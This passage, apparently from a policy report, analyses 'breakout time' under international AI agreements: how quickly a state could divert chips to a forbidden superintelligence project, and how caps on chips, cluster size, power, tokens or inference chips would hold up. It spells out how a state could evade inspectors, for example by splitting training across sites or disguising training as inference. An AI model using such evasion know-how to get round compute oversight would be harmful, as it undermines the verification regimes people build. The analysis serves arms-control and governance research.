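Once the rival's government is confident that it has detected a breakout, it must decide whether to act. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that training AI, unlike firing missiles at data centres, is a normal business activity. Leaders would have to be very sure of both the evidence and the danger. They would also have to consider retaliation. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If leaders decided that war was the greater risk, they would not respond, however long the breakout took.

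Governments could save time by deciding in advance how they would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend an escalation ladder, a sequence of measures from mild to severe that both sides understand beforehand. A ladder makes the first step easier to take, but it may lengthen the overall response, because a government that starts with a mild measure must wait to see whether it works. Three steps of 30 days each would take 90 days, longer than the 60 days in the illustrative case.

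A successful attack may still not stop the project. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a failed attack that, according to researchers who interviewed officials and data centre operators, could have put a whole American facility out of action for months. A state with other data centres could move the work to them. MIRI's critique draws on tabletop exercises in which the two powers regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects and slowed them down. It reports that sabotage had not yet stopped a project in these exercises, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

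A simulation published in 2026 estimates how long the destruction of a country's computing hardware would delay it in building a decisive AI model. It first sets the amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) that such a model would need. It then projects the growth of American and Chinese compute and uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how quickly methods improve. Finally, it removes a share of one country's compute and calculates how much later that country reaches the target. The simulation assumes that the defender keeps to its original building schedule, regardless of cost.

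Under these assumptions, no attack in the last year of development delays superintelligence by more than three years. Even destroying 90 per cent of existing compute in a single attack has little effect on the date, because new chips soon replace those lost. A fleet that had been growing 2.6-fold a year would return to its former size about eight months after losing nine tenths of its chips, if deliveries continued on schedule. Earlier attacks cause longer delays, but governments would have less evidence that an attack was necessary.

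The defender can also make better use of the compute that survives an attack. In the simulation, giving its leading AI company 90 per cent of the surviving compute and of later deliveries, all for research, nearly cancels the delay from a medium-sized attack. Commercial services would suffer, but a government that had just been attacked might accept that.

These results depend on forecasts of chip supply and software progress that could easily be wrong. The assumption about rebuilding favours the defender, since private investors might refuse to replace data centres that a foreign state was willing to destroy. A delay of two or three years would also be valuable if the states used it to negotiate. Still, the simulation gives reason to doubt that a response would end the danger.

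A large civilian fleet therefore shortens a state's breakout and leaves it a reserve of undiverted chips that can continue the work after the rival responds. Suppose the state in the illustrative case owns two million chips and diverts one million, and on day 120 the rival disables all the diverted chips. By then the run has been going for 90 days and has about 55 left. If a copy of the partly trained model survives, the state can spend 30 days converting its other million chips and finish on day 205 instead of day 175, so the response delays it by only 30 days.

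The rival would at least be on the alert by then. If it recognised the second attempt at once, it would have 85 days, enough time for another 60-day response. With four million chips in total, however, the state would have three million in reserve. Those could finish the computation in about 48 days, including conversion, so the second response would come too late. It would also come too late against the smaller fleet if the state had prepared its reserve in advance, because the remaining computation takes only 55 days.

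*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan for a negotiated slowdown, calls such a stock "dry tinder" because it would make a renewed race faster and more dangerous if an agreement collapsed. The author still wants states to build more compute while the agreement lasts, so that developers could use safer but less efficient methods. To reduce the danger, Plan A would have the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada. Each would destroy its machines if the other tried to seize them. This could remove much of the stock quickly without a cap, but only if both governments agreed to keep their most valuable computers within each other's reach.

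### Proposed lengths of breakout time

With so little known about detection and response, proposals for the right breakout time vary widely.

| Length | Where it comes from | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 months, as a minimum | JINSA, on Iran | Judgement of how fast the United States could detect a dash and respond |
| 6.89 months | Gan, on an AI pause | Assumed payoffs and monitoring costs |
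| 1 year | The Iran deal of 2015 | Instructions to the American negotiators |
| 2 to 3 years | A proposal for an AI pause, September 2026 | A wish to have at least 1 year if the estimate is wrong |

The longest target for warning time comes from a proposal modelled on the Iran deal. It defines the forbidden capability as AI that can do its own research without human help, or that could enable biological attacks on people. Its author expects any estimate of AI breakout time to be unreliable, because progress accelerates along the way. He or she would therefore rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. A year is meant to give slow institutions time to react. The author calls this figure somewhat arbitrary, but notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

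The target would be hard to meet. The author estimates that AI that improves itself without human help is only one or two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's level would not be enough. States would have to delete some of the strongest existing models or hold fewer chips.

Planning for a threefold error in the estimated computation is reasonable. In the illustrative case, a run that needed only a third of the expected computation would take 48 days instead of 145, and breakout time would fall from 175 days to 78. To be sure of 120 days despite such an error, the states would have to aim for an estimated breakout time of about 300 days. If detection and response also took twice as long as assumed, 240 days in all, the target would rise to 660 days, or nearly 22 months. Two years is therefore a defensible target for governments that distrust both their estimate of the computation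 and their own speed. Governments that trusted the 60-day figures for detection and response could aim for ten months.

But nobody has measured those figures, and the targets rest mainly on judgement. Modelling of secret projects has the same weakness. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its results as a current best guess, and members of the team had different intuitions about them. Experiments could reduce some of the uncertainty. Two allied governments could have an operator switch a data centre to a mock forbidden workload without telling the inspectors, and time how long the inspectors took to notice. Crisis exercises could measure how long officials take to decide once they have the inspectors' finding. The time sabotage needs to take effect would remain the hardest to test.

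## Would limiting the total number of AI chips keep breakout time long?

The most direct way to keep the forbidden computation slow is to limit the number of chips a state could divert. An agreement could do this in four ways:

- A freeze holds each state's stock at its present size.
- A growth limit lets the stock rise by a fixed percentage each year.
- A national quota sets a separate ceiling for each state.
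- A limit on organisations sets a ceiling for each company or agency, but none for the country.

### Freezing the stock or slowing its growth

If the required computation stays at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, freezing the number of chips keeps breakout time in the illustrative case at 175 days and the safety margin at 55 days. Limiting growth only delays the loss of the margin, which reaches zero when the state can divert about 1.6 million chips. If the fleet grows at a yearly rate *g*, the margin lasts ln 1.61 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

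| Yearly growth of the fleet | Time until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 5 per cent | Almost 10 years |
| 10 per cent | 5 years |
| 25 per cent | 26 months |
| 50 per cent | 14 months |
| 100 per cent | 8 months |
| 160 per cent (the current worldwide rate) | 6 months |

Limiting growth to 25 per cent a year would be drastic for the industry, yet it would make the agreement last only about 20 months longer. Making it last a decade would require holding growth to about 5 per cent a year, which is close to a freeze.

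A freeze preserves whatever margin the states have on the day they sign, even if it is too small. Governments that wanted to allow for a threefold error in the estimate of the required computation would need an estimated breakout time of about 300 days, which would limit the state to about 540,000 divertible chips instead of the million it could divert today. A breakout time of one year would limit it to about 430,000, and the most cautious target, 660 days, would limit it to about 230,000, a cut of more than three quarters.

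An agreement can limit only the total stock of chips, because each state decides for itself how many to divert. The state in the illustrative case owns two million chips and diverts half. If it diverted all of them, the run would take 72 days and the breakout 102, which is too short for a rival that needs 120. To guard against full diversion, the agreement would have to cap the stock at 1.6 million chips. That may be stricter than necessary, since a state that cut off all its AI customers at once would be detected in much less than 60 days. But negotiators would have to agree on what share of diverted chips to guard against, because the cap depends heavily on it.

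### What counts towards the cap

A cap on the number of devices would fail quickly, because companies replace old chips with faster ones. Suppose a state has a million H100s and each year replaces a fifth of them with chips four times as fast. After one year it still has a million chips, but their combined computing power equals that of 1.6 million H100s, which is enough to eliminate the margin the cap was meant to preserve.

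The cap therefore has to count computing power, and even that may not be enough, because the capacity to run models on long tasks has been growing faster than arithmetic speed. If arithmetic speed were frozen, a state could still add this capacity by replacing old chips with ones that have better memory. If the forbidden project consists of thousands of AI systems doing research, the agreement would also need to limit memory.

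Negotiators also have to decide whether to count consumer hardware, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers. These are far slower and more scattered than data centre chips, but they are numerous. Plan A treats them as a later risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan suggests acting if production seems likely to reach about twice its current level. States could then ration consumer chips with tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI, or both.

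Under a freeze measured in computing power, a company that installs a chip as fast as four H100s has to take four H100s out of use. It could destroy them in front of inspectors or put them in sealed storage. Destroying them is safer, because a state could break the seals and reinstall stored chips. If the state in the illustrative case had another million H100s in storage, reinstalling them would cut the run from 145 days to 72. Storage would be as safe as destruction only if reinstalling the chips took long enough to make up for the shorter run.

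Chips also wear out, and a participant in the online discussion of Plan A guesses that most of them fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, breakout time in the illustrative case would rise from 175 days to about 256 after two years and 313 after three. A complete ban on new chips would therefore lengthen breakout time by itself, while a freeze that permits replacement would only keep it constant. Under either rule, inspectors would have to see the dead chips, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken and hide them.

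### Quotas for countries and companies

The United States once tried to set chip quotas for individual countries. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule the Biden administration published in January 2025, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could have as many advanced chips as they wanted. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained subject to a near-total ban. The remaining countries, roughly 120, could each import up to a fixed amount from 2025 to 2027.

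The rule measured that amount in "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. The product is about the same for each number format a chip uses, so a quota in these units avoids the ambiguity over formats in the illustrative case. Each country's quota was 790 million units, enough for about 50,000 H100s. With that many chips, the illustrative run would take nearly eight years.

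But the rule wasn't meant to give warning of a breakout. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States wanted to stop advanced chips from reaching China through third countries while still letting American companies build abroad, because demand for compute was growing too fast for them to build only at home. The rule therefore let approved American companies exceed the national quotas if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one of the capped countries.

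Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American companies and send their customers to foreign competitors. The capped group included friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland and Israel. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

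The quotas never took full effect, so we don't know whether they would have held. They do show that a government can define a quota in computing power and write it into its export rules without the consent of the countries it limits. The quotas could have worked because the United States and its allies controlled the supply of the best chips. But a deterrence regime needs limits on both the United States and China, and export quotas could not limit China's own production, nor could any foreign supplier impose a quota on the United States.

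The American quotas also counted only new deliveries, not chips already in a country, so nobody had to retire an old chip to import a new one. A quota meant to preserve breakout time would have to cover the whole installed stock, including chips that a country's companies keep abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in another country, the American government may be able to order the company to use it for a forbidden project, and the host government can seize it. A cautious agreement would therefore count the data centre's chips against both countries.

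Negotiators would then need a basis for setting each country's limit. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the proposal, finds no obvious basis for Plan A's limits on robots, which would accompany its limits on compute. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. With chips, the United States would favor limits based on existing stocks because it has more chips, and China would favor a per-person limit because it has more people.

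A limit on how many chips each organisation can hold would do the least to slow a state. Suppose ten companies each hold 100,000 chips. One company alone would need about four years for the illustrative run. A government that ordered all ten to work together would have a million chips and need 145 days, plus any time to connect them. The limit would help against a company acting without its government's knowledge. If it covered only the leading AI developers, it would also miss much of the stock, because most AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

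### What the proposed agreements would limit

Few published proposals would cap the total number of chips. The phrase "compute cap" usually refers to a limit on the computation used to build a single AI system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning any system built with more than 10^24 FLOP and requiring states to regulate those above 10^21. States would report the location and number of advanced chips they held in large concentrations, but they could keep buying more. The treaty would also ban human-level AI until an international agency was convinced that developers could build it safely.

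The fleet in the illustrative case would pass 10^24 FLOP after about 42 minutes. A rival with instruments in the data centre would then have proof of a violation on the first day of the run, without having to argue about whether the model was dangerous. But the run would take as long as it would without the treaty, unless the ban on strong models lengthened it somewhat by leaving the state with a weaker model to start from. Miotti comes closest to addressing warning time in an article on emergency plans, which would require states to test regularly whether they could detect and halt a dangerous training run.

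MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the same upper threshold and many more enforcement measures. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. These limits are low; the draft estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the maximum. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips and move them into monitored facilities, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

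The draft is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its monitoring would shorten the time needed to detect a breakout attempt, but the draft sets no target for breakout time, and a cap on the total number of chips is not among its main controls.

Faster detection could make up for a growing fleet only temporarily. If monitoring cut detection time in the illustrative case from 60 days to 10, detection and response would take 70 days, and the state could have up to 3.6 million divertible chips before the margin was gone. At the current rate of growth, the margin would run out after 16 months instead of six. Even instant detection would extend this only to about 20 months. An agreement that relies on monitoring therefore needs some limit on the stock of chips to last, unless it can also lengthen conversion or shorten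 the response.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* argues that controlling the chip supply is feasible because only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, nearly all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of them. Auditors at the factories would make sure that every new chip went to a licensed data centre, where both governments could see how its owner used it. The two governments would raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

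Under Plan A, the location of almost every chip would be known, but the number of chips could still grow enormously. In a supplement to the plan, the world's stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and by between 25 and 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. As quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan would cap the production of robots and compute at fourfold growth a year, with tradable permits, and the American ceiling in 2032 would be five billion H100-equivalents. A tenth of that stock could in principle finish the illustrative run in about seven hours, so breakout time would consist almost entirely of the 30 days of conversion.

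The growth limit has other purposes. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start, and China would have reason to fear it. Limits on both sides would prevent such a race. They might also slow the rebuilding of chip factories if the agreement collapsed. To stop a breakout, however, the plan relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's new data centres.

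### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson, a researcher on the transition to advanced AI, argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this growth could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no agreement. Plan A would hold software just short of an intelligence explosion (another name for an intelligence recursion) while computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson compares the added computing power to dry wood piled in the streets of a city that has stopped a fire at its gates.

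The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, a hundredfold increase makes it 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040.

A rival would lose the ability to respond in time long before then. If detection and response take 120 days, the year-long explosion becomes too fast to stop once compute has grown about fivefold. That growth would take about a year at the pace planned for the early 2030s, or about seven years if compute grew by 25 per cent a year.

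Davidson sees a similar danger in software. Under Plan A, companies would publish new methods, and the governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A state that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden methods at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough compute to attempt an intelligence explosion, so each government would have more rivals to watch and more reason to move first.

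How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the agreement. If an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could add little to the risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction were only 10 per cent, the extra chips could greatly increase that risk.

The figures for speed are probably too high at the extreme. A comment on the online version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that some steps in research take a fixed time. If an experiment takes a week to show a result, more chips won't speed it up. Research would then have a minimum length, just as conversion sets a minimum length for the illustrative breakout. But this would protect deterrence only if the minimum were longer than the time a rival needs to detect and respond. A minimum that kept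 a year of research from being done in a day would not be enough if the research could still be done in a month.

*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of risk. Its author expects the outcome to depend more on how well researchers can control AI when the explosion starts, and a longer agreement gives them more time to learn. The author also notes that people and AI systems would have some influence over the explosion's speed. These are reasonable points about losing control of AI, but they are less reassuring to a rival state, because even a well-controlled breakout would succeed if it ended before the rival could act.

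Davidson raised this problem when he commented on a draft of the plan, so its designers knew about it before publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives their answer in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He accepts that if the race resumed after the deal, it would use ten or even a hundred times as much compute and go faster. He proposes making the growth reversible. If the agreement fails, the states should destroy every data centre built since it began, so that they start again with roughly the compute they had before. In the illustrative case, this would bring breakout time back to 175 days, provided the states did it in time.

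Forethought doubts that it would. Taking several days to detect a breakout could be too slow by the 2030s, and a state that planned its breakout could first prepare to defend its data centres or copy its models out of them. Davidson worries most about whether the cheated state would carry out its threat to destroy the other side's data centres. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the new American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy factories and robots, and by then that could mean destroying most of the physical economy.

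Carrying out the threat could even weaken the state that had kept to the deal. In Plan A's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. Each also keeps a reserve in "cold storage" that the other can't destroy. These reserves are in proportion to the shares of compute they held before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent and China 8 per cent. If each destroyed the other's data centres, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth of it.

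Davidson would rather stop building chips and chip factories first and let AI improve slowly through better software, mainly because this choice is easier to reverse. Governments can build more compute later if they conclude that it would be safe. But if they start by building and then find that they can't verify or enforce the agreement, they have to persuade each other to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world.

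Davidson acknowledges that a freeze has drawbacks for safety. Developers with less compute may turn to smaller models that reason in internal codes nobody can follow, instead of large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall and only leans towards starting with the freeze.

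The AI Futures Project has since acknowledged that a version of Plan A that mainly limited compute instead of algorithms would meet his objection and might be easier to enforce. In the discussion following the project's announcement, one participant proposed such a version, called "Plan A*", in which software would keep improving, but more slowly because of heavy restrictions on the supply of compute. The participant thought this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with the published one.

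Another participant in the discussion would go further and have states destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the lithography machines that print their circuits. The participant estimates that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. The participant also doubts that regulators could slow research by more than a factor of two, since they would have to judge each new method while companies and foreign governments argued with them. Governments have more experience controlling physical objects, such as chips and factories, than research.

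The main worry about such a limit was secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives a state little advantage when chips are plentiful, but it might be the largest anywhere if almost no others existed. With the methods assumed in the illustrative case, that many chips would take about four years to complete the run. If the secret project found methods ten times as efficient, the run would take only 145 days.

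## Could a limit on cluster size or inference capacity work instead?

A cap on the total stock takes chips away from companies that only want to serve customers. Under a limit on cluster size, companies could own as many chips as they liked, provided they never connected more than a set number closely enough to work on one job. This would hardly affect serving customers, because each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips and exchanges nothing with the other copies. It would hinder large training runs much more, since developers have usually carried them out in one or a few data centres.

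Suppose an agreement limits clusters to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the million chips in the illustrative case are split equally among ten sites. A breakout confined to one site would take about four years. The limit would be well worth adopting if the ten sites could not work together.

### How separate sites train one model

A training run is usually split among groups of chips, each of which holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of a batch of data. Each group computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight so the model does better on that data. The groups average their gradients, make the same change to every copy and start on the next batch. Without this exchange, the copies would turn into different models.

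The chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. No step can finish until every participant has, as *Agora* (2026) explains, so one slow or broken chip holds up the rest. The exchanges are also very large, because the chips send each other gradients, and a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train over home internet connections, because each of about 235,000 exchanges would take eight days.

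DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every site receives the same model and a different portion of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
4. The sites average these movements and use the result to update the shared model, much as they would use a gradient.
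5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and starts again.

If the sites exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step, they send one five-hundredth as much. Later versions send the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips don't have to wait. Developers can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reduced each exchange more than 146-fold by rounding and sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later exchanges.

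But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average can be worse than a model trained in one place. The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from earlier experiments that a run on eight sites needs about 1.5 times as much computation as a run on one site to reach the same quality. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives six times as much.

### What the experiments found

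Covenant-72B is one of the largest models trained over the ordinary internet. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Participants could join and leave during the run, and each was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a conventional data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 per cent against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models were trained on different data with different methods. The results show that training over the internet works at this size, but not how much it reduced the model's quality.

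Google DeepMind made a cleaner comparison in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), training the same models in the usual way and with eight groups of chips that never waited for one another. A model with five billion weights averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests with the eight groups and 70.1 per cent with ordinary training. The results were also close at nine billion weights, the largest size compared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another run, with 12 billion weights, across four regions of the United States. It matched training in a single data centre while using 236 times less bandwidth.

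*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for the same training at one site. That is a substantial loss for only three sites, but small models may exaggerate the problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which distributed training methods became more effective as models grew, and in some settings beat ordinary training. A state attempting a breakout would presumably train a very large model.

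Developers have tried larger models, but there is less evidence about the quality of the results. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model with 107 billion weights over a one-gigabit-per-second network, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

No public experiment comes close to the scale of a breakout. Training Covenant-72B took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the illustrative run. Epoch AI doubts that projects that train models over the internet will catch up with the leading laboratories this decade. Its main reason is that volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips, but a state that takes over its commercial data centres already has them.

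### How much time a cluster limit would add

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from MIRI, gives the example of 20 data centres, each with 5,000 H100s, doing the work of one with 100,000. Even if splitting a training run this way made it 30 per cent more expensive, a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford the difference.

The delay matters more for deterrence than the money does. If the ten sites in the illustrative case work together at an assumed 70 per cent efficiency, the run takes 207 days. The breakout then takes about 237 days, compared with 175 without a cluster limit, which raises the safety margin from 55 days to 117. But if the fleet keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the larger margin is gone after about ten months, compared with six months for the original margin.

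A stricter limit would add more time. In Epoch AI's extrapolation, each eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the computation by 1.5. Applying this factor to the illustrative case gives the following breakout times.

| Sites | Chips at each site | Computation needed, relative to one site | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 175 days |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.6 | 257 days |
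| 100 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 385 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 586 days |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.0 | 902 days |

On these figures, a limit of 100 chips would satisfy even governments that wanted 660 days. But the lower rows extrapolate a rule from eight sites to thousands, and a limit that low would also stop companies from training ordinary commercial models efficiently. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, likewise estimates that a developer could pool sites too small to register, at a growing loss of efficiency, though this estimate extrapolates far beyond tested scale. Rahman favours chip tracking and whistleblower programmes as countermeasures.

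A state with fast cables between its sites could avoid most of the delay. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run on 23 American sites that draw ten gigawatts in all and are joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so the copies of the model would not drift apart. The run would take at most 5 per cent longer than at a single site, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. In the illustrative case, a 5 per cent delay would bring breakout time to 182 days, only a week more than with no cluster limit.

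Companies have a commercial reason to build such networks because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several nearby data centre buildings, and Microsoft plans to link large sites in different regions. An agreement would therefore have to count sites with fast links between them as one cluster, and regulate cables as well as buildings.

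At the scale of a million chips, splitting the work could even save time. In Google DeepMind's simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training did useful work only 58 per cent of the time, even though it could carry on with fewer chips after a failure. Eight independent groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, or 1.5 times as much, which is about enough to cancel the loss that Epoch AI attributes to eight sites. The gain is uncertain because the failures were simulated and the real experiments used far fewer chips, but the result still gives negotiators reason not to count on a 30 per cent loss.

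The sites' independence also makes sabotage less effective. If the rival disables one of the ten sites on day 120, the other nine can finish the breakout on about day 250 instead of day 237. To stop the breakout, the rival would have to disable most of the sites or keep them from exchanging updates. A cluster limit would also give every law-abiding AI company a reason to perfect distributed training methods, which its government could later use for a breakout.

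### Four ways to limit inference

A cluster limit does little to constrain a project in which thousands of AI systems do research, because each system can run on its own small group of chips. Negotiators might therefore limit inference capacity directly. They could measure it by chips, electricity or the tokens that companies serve, or allow new capacity only on chips designed mainly for inference.

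A limit based on counting chips amounts to a cap on the total stock. Electricity is easier to measure, since a utility can meter a whole data centre without learning anything about the work done inside. But chips become about 1.6 times as efficient each year, so a power limit would still let computing power grow by up to 60 per cent a year. A state that replaced its chips fast enough could use up the 55-day margin in a year without drawing any more power.

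A limit on tokens would match what customers buy, but the number of tokens a state produces is a poor measure of its computing power. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a formula in which a model performs about two operations per weight for every token it processes. A token from a model that uses a trillion weights therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation as one from a model that uses ten billion. Inspectors would have to know which model produced each token, and companies would object to telling them.

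A more serious problem is that a token limit leaves hardware idle. Suppose all two million of the state's chips are serving customers when it signs an agreement that freezes the number of tokens. If its fleet then grew for a year at the worldwide rates in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2.6-fold for computing power, 4.6-fold for capacity to run models on long tasks), it would equal 5.2 million H100s, and 22 per cent of it could serve all the permitted tokens. The other four million could complete the illustrative breakout in about 66 days without taking any chips from customers. The rival would therefore not see a sudden shortage of commercial capacity, one of its few early signs of a breakout.

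A token limit would slow the growth of the fleet as long as profit alone drove purchases, because companies would have little reason to buy chips they weren't allowed to use. But a government planning a breakout could pay for idle chips and describe them as a reserve. Even without new purchases, any improvement that let companies serve the same number of tokens with fewer chips would free some of the existing ones.

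Chips that could run models but not train them would be a better solution if anyone could make them. Training works backwards through the model to find how each weight contributed to an error, and some inference chips lack the operations for this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that designing and testing suitably restricted chips would take at least two years, and mass production longer. It warns that making them robust may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible", because a capable state could move the missing operations to other chips or approximate them. The restriction would work better against companies than against states, because companies have fewer resources and are more likely to have whistleblowers. Restricted chips would not hinder a project that needed only inference.

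### When serving and training are the same work

Even a perfect limit on training would leave a gap, because much of modern training consists of running models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues trace this connection between training and running models to games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, so the moves it generated became its training data. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason through math and programming problems.

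Generating the attempts is inference. The company Prime Intellect spread its INTELLECT-2 training run over the internet, and according to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. The generating machines didn't need fast links to the others because they could work with a version of the model that was a few updates old.

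If the illustrative breakout used chips in the same proportion, 800,000 of the million would do work that closely resembled serving customers. Only 200,000 would need to train in the narrow sense, and under a limit of 100,000 chips per cluster they would fit on two sites. The other 800,000 might also need little preparation, since commercial operators have already set them up to run models, so conversion could take less than 30 days. This wouldn't apply to a state that had to train a new model from scratch, but a state with a strong commercial model has already finished that stage, and most of the remaining computation could well be reinforcement learning.

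Existing laws offer little guidance on where to set the limit. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the main legal thresholds places an obligation on inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10^26. Yet a developer can make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model used much more computation to answer. In the formula for breakout time, *F* would then be a hundred times smaller, although the state would need a large inference fleet to use the capability.

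Inspectors could try to distinguish training from inference by measuring power or network traffic. MIRI offers a rough example in which chips reach 40 per cent of their peak speed in training and 20 per cent in inference. A state could disguise training by slowing it to 20 per cent, which would lengthen the illustrative breakout from 175 days to 319. The state would still gain if the disguise delayed detection by more than 144 days. Inspectors might do better if they had brief access to the operator's code, recorded the power use of an approved job and later checked that the chips' power use still matched that record. Even then, a model generating attempts for reinforcement learning could look much like the same model answering customers.

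### Which limits would hold against a state

A state that has decided to break out will ignore the limit, so the limit delays it only by the time it takes to undo whatever it did to comply.

| Limit | How a state could get around it | Delay in the illustrative case |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens served | Stop enforcing the limit | None |
| Cluster size, with fast links between sites | Use the links for one run | About a week |
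| Cluster size, with slow links | Exchange updates less often | About two months |
| Electricity | Take power from other users, if the grid can deliver it | Unknown |
| Chips designed only for inference | Replace them or find a way to train on them | Unknown; none if inference is enough |

Unlike a state, a company would have to keep to a limit on tokens or cluster size for as long as the law required, and its employees and auditors could report it if it didn't. Like a cap on each organisation's chips, these limits would therefore help against a company acting alone. A dishonest company might still rent many small clusters from different cloud providers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting up bank transactions to avoid money-laundering reports. Its government could require the providers to share their records, but there is no higher authority that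 could require the same of a state.

Ansari reaches a similar judgement about controls on inference in general. Of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. But none is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system itself, because that state controls the software and records that most of the mechanisms depend on.

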